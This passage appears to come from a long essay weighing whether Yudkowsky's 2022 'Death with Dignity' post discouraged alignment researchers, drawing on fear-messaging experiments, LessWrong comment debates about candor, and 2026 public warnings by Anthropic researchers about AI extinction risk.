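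Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thought this was quite unlikely, though it might depend on what counted as getting into alignment. Habryka wasn't sure about "most", but he had heard the same thing very often from newcomers over the previous year or two, and had seen them cite the April post more than any other. He presumably met many newcomers through his job, which makes him a better witness than most, but the people he met were probably more likely than others to read LessWrong.

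### What the testimony can show

People who feel strongly about a post are more likely to comment on it, and someone who lost interest in alignment after reading this one had little reason to write anything. Later conversations with newcomers have the same problem, because people who work on alignment meet those who joined the field and not those who stayed away.

People in the alignment field are poorly placed to judge whether the post discouraged more researchers than it recruited, because they rarely meet those it discouraged. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it persuaded 100 readers to take up alignment and 300 to drop the idea. A year later, people in the field would have met many of the 100 and hardly any of the 300, and would conclude that the post had been excellent for recruitment. They would say much the same if 300 had taken up alignment and 100 had dropped the idea.

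Even the newcomers who credit the post might have entered the field without it. PaLM and DALL-E 2 appeared within a week of it, and that week's news was enough to change Not Relevant's view of how soon AGI would arrive. ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Someone who became curious about AI after trying ChatGPT might have looked for essays on the risks, found the post, and later remembered it as what persuaded them.

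The testimony shows that the post discouraged some people and encouraged others, but not which effect was larger. A survey that asked alignment researchers about their morale before and after April 2022 would help, but none seems to exist. Bensinger's 2021 survey asked people how likely they thought disaster was, not how they felt about their work.

### Experiments with alarming messages

Experiments can isolate the effect of a frightening message because researchers decide at random who gets it. Many such experiments concern health. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 groups containing about 27,000 people. Frightening messages changed attitudes, intentions and behavior in the intended direction, and the average person who got one scored higher on these measures than about 61% of the comparison group. The researchers found no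 conditions under which the messages backfired.

This is evidence against the idea that frightening people generally makes them give up. But the frightening messages worked better when they also told people that they could do something and that it would help. An anti-smoking leaflet can easily do this because quitting greatly reduces the risk. Yudkowsky told readers that what he recommended would almost certainly fail to save them, which health campaigns rarely say.

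Climate change is a closer comparison, since one person's effort makes little difference to the outcome. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell, Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2024) tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share information about it, and effort on a tedious task that paid for real trees.

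An intervention designed to provoke negative emotions increased willingness to share information by 12.1%, the largest effect in the study. The interventions that most increased belief and policy support used other methods, and their effects were only 2.3% and 2.6%, respectively. None of the eleven interventions increased how much of the tree-planting task people did, and several reduced it.

Bad news may therefore make people talk more without making them work more. That fits the response to the post, which drew more than 500 comments, while the recruit who described their plans in the most detail intended to spend four days on the problem. But the participants in the climate study were mostly members of the public, and the researchers measured their responses soon after a brief exercise, so the results are weak evidence about a student choosing a career or a researcher who thinks about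 extinction every day. People also know how to reduce carbon emissions, but not how to reduce the risk that Yudkowsky described.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested messages about AI itself in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three experiments, they showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, but not less concerned about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured concern, so they don't show whether worried people would act, or whether a researcher would be discouraged.

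An experiment on the April post would need to test its combination of a hopeless forecast and an achievable goal. Dignity could give readers the sense that their effort will accomplish something if they accept it as a goal, but Mawrak and joraine didn't. The post also gives readers very little to do next, and those who wanted specific tasks had to find Bensinger's list in the comments or hear from Chris Leong.

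## The case for stating pessimistic beliefs openly

Even if the post discouraged more people than it recruited, Yudkowsky may have been right to publish it. Keeping the forecast private would have had drawbacks too, and some readers thought a belief this important should be public whatever it did to morale. Yudkowsky argues for speaking openly in the post's third, fourth and fifth questions. His argument is mostly predictions about how people behave, which evidence could support or undermine.

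### Neither panic nor comfort

In the third question, the imaginary reader asks whether to run through the streets wailing about doom. Yudkowsky answers that this wouldn't be dignified, and that anyone who needs to break down should do it in their bedroom or with a trusted friend. His practical reason is that onlookers would associate the belief with people who "act like idiots and can't control their emotions". If a miracle then appeared, the people who understood it would have a harder time getting others to listen.

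Researchers could test this by giving the same warning to randomly chosen audiences, calmly to some and tearfully to others, and asking how much each audience believed it. Yudkowsky's prediction is plausible, but the opposite could be true, since people may doubt that someone who calmly announces the end of the world means it.

The reader then proposes lying to keep everyone cheerful. Yudkowsky answers that if everyone is going to die anyway, he would rather speak plainly first. He also argues that if good people lied, nobody could learn anything from what they said, and good people could no longer coordinate with each other or with anyone else.

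Suppose a researcher's evidence about whether an AI system is safe is right 90% of the time, and a listener starts at even odds. If the researcher always reports the evidence honestly, the listener should be 90% confident after hearing that the system is safe. If the researcher reports a tenth of the bad news as good, the listener should be only about 83% confident, and if half, about 63%. If the researcher reports all of the bad news as good, the listener learns nothing. Occasional lies therefore make the researcher's reports less informative, but not worthless.

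Yudkowsky also asks why anyone should believe the liars when hope appears and they need people to face the truth and act. In this example, people should believe them, because a researcher who lies only to reassure never raises a false alarm on purpose. An alarm from that researcher is as informative as one from an honest person. But listeners who discover the lies may not assume that all of them were reassuring. They have learned that the researcher says whatever seems to help the cause, and a false alarm may help it too. Experiments could measure how much trust people lose after discovering a well-meant lie, but Yudkowsky cites none.

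### Why he stopped trying not to alarm people

In his fifth answer, Yudkowsky accepts the risk of panic partly because trying to avoid it "hasn't particularly worked". He may be right that staying quiet failed, but that doesn't show that speaking openly would have worked better.

Yudkowsky's claim that there are no plans left for panic to disrupt depends on his forecast. Kosoy, who put the chance of success at about 30%, could reasonably think some plans were worth protecting, such as cooperation between safety researchers and AI companies. This argument for candor is strongest for people who already share Yudkowsky's despair.

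Yudkowsky's prediction that open talk would help people survive is hard to test. Nobody can compare worlds that survive with worlds that don't, and even a correlation wouldn't show that talk helped, because a world in which the danger was obvious would probably have both more open talk and better odds. The nearest available test is whether governments acted sooner on earlier dangers when specialists warned them bluntly. Yudkowsky has some support from the public's response after MIRI began to address it in 2023, since non-specialists reacted more sensibly than MIRI had predicted. By then, though, ChatGPT had made many people curious about AI.

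### Equal scrutiny for optimists and pessimists

The critic who had asked MIRI for a clarification wrote that Yudkowsky's statements had caused confusion and concern. Bensinger suspected that the critic wanted stricter standards for pessimists than for optimists. He replied that high and low estimates of P(doom) are both factual claims and by default deserve the same scrutiny, skepticism and wariness. He didn't want norms that made people censor themselves because their views were worrying.

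Scrutinizing optimistic and pessimistic claims equally is a good rule, and easy to break by accident. A risk estimate of 0.1% sounds moderate and one of 99.9% sounds unhinged, but each is about ten bits of evidence away from even odds. However, the evidence needed to reach each estimate depends on where you start. The median AI researcher in the 2024 survey answered 5% to one version of the question. From there, 0.1% is less than six bits away and 99.9% is more than fourteen. A person who starts at 5% can therefore scrutinize both claims equally and still ask Yudkowsky for much more evidence than someone who says 0.1%. Bensinger could reply that many of the researchers surveyed had never studied the problem closely, so their median is a poor place to start.

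The critic objected that Yudkowsky had announced an extreme probability without explaining his reasoning or what had changed his mind, but denied wanting a higher standard for pessimists.

Kosoy defended the post although she disagreed with its forecast. She upvoted it because she thought a group is more likely to converge on the truth if its members state their beliefs, and because she found Yudkowsky's beliefs informative. Suppose seven researchers put the risk of doom at 10% and three put it at 90%. Their average is 34%, but if the three pessimists keep quiet, everyone will hear only 10%, and the pessimists may start to doubt themselves for no good reason. Another defender thought that Yudkowsky had bottled up a lot of thoughts, and that publishing them let others push back.

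### What the objections are aimed at

Believing that humanity is almost certainly doomed, saying so, and choosing when and how to say so are separate acts. Critics who think Yudkowsky's estimate of the probability of doom is far too high object to the belief. If he kept quiet, the belief would be no more accurate, and his critics couldn't find the mistake. Most of the other objections are to how he stated the belief.

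The commenter DPiepgrass thought Yudkowsky's biggest problem might be that he didn't explain his models in this post or in *AGI Ruin*. DPiepgrass also expected the rhetoric to backfire. If a fairly harmless AGI arrived first, there might still be time for alignment work, but people would quote Yudkowsky's old posts and laugh at him and MIRI.

Another commenter said missing reasons matter for policy because arguments on LessWrong can reach a wide audience. Influential bloggers read the site, more widely read writers follow the bloggers, and journalists follow those writers. But the bloggers could not evaluate an argument that relied on Yudkowsky's intuition, and the commenter thought this was why some of them had neither endorsed nor rejected it.

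One reader, almost certainly Thomas Kwa, upvoted the post because he had read a private draft of Yudkowsky's arguments, which later became *AGI Ruin*. He found the draft so informative that he would have given up several months of his life to read it. He called the post "opaque and confusing" and wasn't sure it did more good than harm. He conceded most of what the critics said, because he upvoted it for reasons other readers couldn't see. One critic had complained that the published dialogues were so long and complicated that the blogger Scott Alexander had summarized only one of them. Bensinger replied that he would rather share too much and rely on discussion and summaries afterwards.

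Some readers deferred to Yudkowsky's pessimism. One who upvoted the post wrote that they considered the most likely outcome to be whatever Yudkowsky and MIRI thought it was, because Yudkowsky's and MIRI's reasoning seemed so good. This weakens Kosoy's defence. If 50 people adopt Yudkowsky's estimate, a newcomer who asks around will count 51 pessimists, although only Yudkowsky has made an independent judgment.

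Bensinger tried to discourage this. When the commenter RHollerith suggested that Yudkowsky's post drew on conversations with dozens of people, Bensinger replied that Yudkowsky's views came mainly from his own reading and thinking, and that most people working full-time on alignment had far lower estimates. He called Yudkowsky "still some guy who can be wrong about things", and thought founders were more likely to be wrong in a young, messy field than in a normal science. It would have helped if Yudkowsky had written this in the post, where he mentions weighing other people's opinions only in the sarcastic answer to the sixth question.

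Other commenters worried about support outside the community. One commenter's brother had decided not to worry about AGI, partly because he saw Yudkowsky as an alarmist and partly because the whole group seemed "culty" and "obviously wrong" to him. His main examples were Roko's basilisk and the AI-box experiments. Roko's basilisk is a thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who didn't help to create it. Yudkowsky banned discussion of it on LessWrong, which made it famous. In the AI-box experiments, Yudkowsky played an AI trying to talk a person into releasing it, and he refused to publish the transcripts.

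The brother's case is weaker evidence against candor than it first appears, because although he disliked the alarm, both of his examples are about Yudkowsky keeping something from the public. The commenter Yitz, who thought Yudkowsky was bad at public relations, said that anyone who had studied how suppressed stories spread could have predicted the ban's effect. A defender replied that without Yudkowsky far fewer people would have heard of the problem. Both may be right, since Yudkowsky persuaded some people and put off others.

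The commenter TAG wanted the community to hire public-relations staff. Another, jeronimo196, objected that good public relations requires a filter between what you think and what you say, which a community committed to radical honesty couldn't accept. TAG answered that honesty isn't the same as frankness, and that the filter need only apply to official public statements. Vaniver argued that people who already know which plan to carry out can watch their words, but people still looking for a plan, as MIRI was in 2022, need to think aloud, even though doing so has drawbacks.

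Another objection to the post's manner is that it ends with a joke, which undermines its praise of plain speech. By Yudkowsky's own reasoning, people can learn from a speaker only if they can tell when the speaker means it, and many readers couldn't. But his argument for candor would be just as strong without the April Fools' joke. The distress some readers felt is a more serious objection, because the forecast itself caused it. That distress is a reason to consider who will hear such a forecast, and perhaps not to press it on people who haven't asked.

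### Soares's argument for courage

In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) of MIRI urged people working on AI policy to say what they really believed, loudly and often. He thought listeners take their cue from the speaker and learn to dismiss a belief if the speaker seems ashamed of it. At one dinner he encouraged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official, but the boldest concern they raised was that AI might help Iran with nuclear material. The official replied that a bigger worry was superintelligence wiping everyone out, perhaps starting within three years.

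Soares's better evidence came from seeking endorsements for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thought he and Yudkowsky had approached seven national security professionals, of whom five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one was too busy. But that is a small sample, and praising a book doesn't commit anyone to a policy. Most elected officials also declined to comment publicly, even when they praised the book in private.

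Soares also described a disagreement about SB 1047, a California bill that would more or less have required AI companies to file annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be more explicit about extinction. The legislature weakened and passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it. A friend who had helped write it concluded that it had still been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too timid. Politicians had seen it as an attempt by big companies to keep out competitors, which he found somewhat understandable because people who expected everyone to die wouldn't ask for annual reports. He admitted that the episode fit both explanations. The friend later found the endorsements surprising, but noted that boldness working in 2025 didn't mean it would have worked in 2023.

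Soares used "courage" to describe the content of what people say. He thought it was entirely compatible with politely telling a senator that they needn't agree, which is close to what Yudkowsky had said about wailing in the streets. One person who disagreed with Soares on many subjects supported him on this point, but wasn't convinced that people should always share their concerns. They advised anyone who does share them to work out which position they can state with confidence, which needn't be that everyone will die, and to state it without embarrassment. Another commenter warned against treating a belief as obvious in front of people who don't hold it, because they may feel that the speaker thinks they are stupid.

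### Insiders who say they are afraid

People who work for AI companies face a suspicion that Yudkowsky mostly didn't, because they may profit from making their product sound powerful. In October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published an essay saying that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). Regulatory capture here means getting rules written to suit your own company. Sacks's charge, even if true, wouldn't show whether Clark's fears were justified, but it would give people a reason to look for evidence other than Clark's word.

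Stronger evidence for that suspicion came in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives and senior researchers choose their words in the press "to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. In a post reproduced in NDTV's *Jacob's Right* (2026), Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

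International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits as Safety Lead Puts Over 10% Odds* reported a follow-up in which Hubinger said that current models pose a low risk and that he was worried about superintelligence arising from self-improving AI. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned. Wendy Hall, a computer scientist who advises the United Nations, was shocked, but thought some of the messaging could be "PR and marketing" as Anthropic and OpenAI approached stock-market listings. That doesn't explain Coxon's warning well, because he had given up his job. Hubinger still had his, but saying "we don't have a plan" seems unlikely to reassure investors.

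Scripps News' *Gambling with our lives* reported that Hubinger had put the chance under 10%, the opposite of what he wrote. Yudkowsky's "0%" had left even sympathetic readers unsure what he meant, but people can also misreport a precise number.

The critics of 2026 repeated several arguments from 2022. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, wrote that Coxon had offered no evidence and little detail about how AI would kill everyone, and that earlier warnings had not come true. DPiepgrass had predicted this mockery. But the warnings were about future systems, so the harmlessness of past ones doesn't refute them. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on it. That is a useful warning against deferring to insiders, but they are still the best source on what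 they believe.

Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, rejected the forecast and thought that constant attention to the end of the world had made AI's existing harms worse. But he liked that Coxon's thread had shown what people at OpenAI and Anthropic were thinking. Kosoy had upvoted Yudkowsky's post for much the same reason.

Earlier in 2026, Bensinger had accused Anthropic of an "egregious candor gap" between its average public statement and its leaders' most frightening ones. His test was whether the company's statements, weighted by prominence, would give an uninformed person an adequate idea of the danger. Dario Amodei had once said there was a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", but only when asked on stage, and Bensinger thought few outsiders would know what he meant. A defender of Anthropic replied that its leaders really were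 less pessimistic than MIRI. Bensinger answered that people who think they have a chance of solving alignment can still warn loudly about what happens if they fail, and that he wasn't asking Anthropic's leaders to call the situation hopeless.

Coxon's account supports Bensinger's charge, but it is one person's report of private conversations. Outsiders could check it by surveying AI company staff anonymously and comparing their answers with what their employers say in public. Bensinger's 2021 survey could be a starting point.
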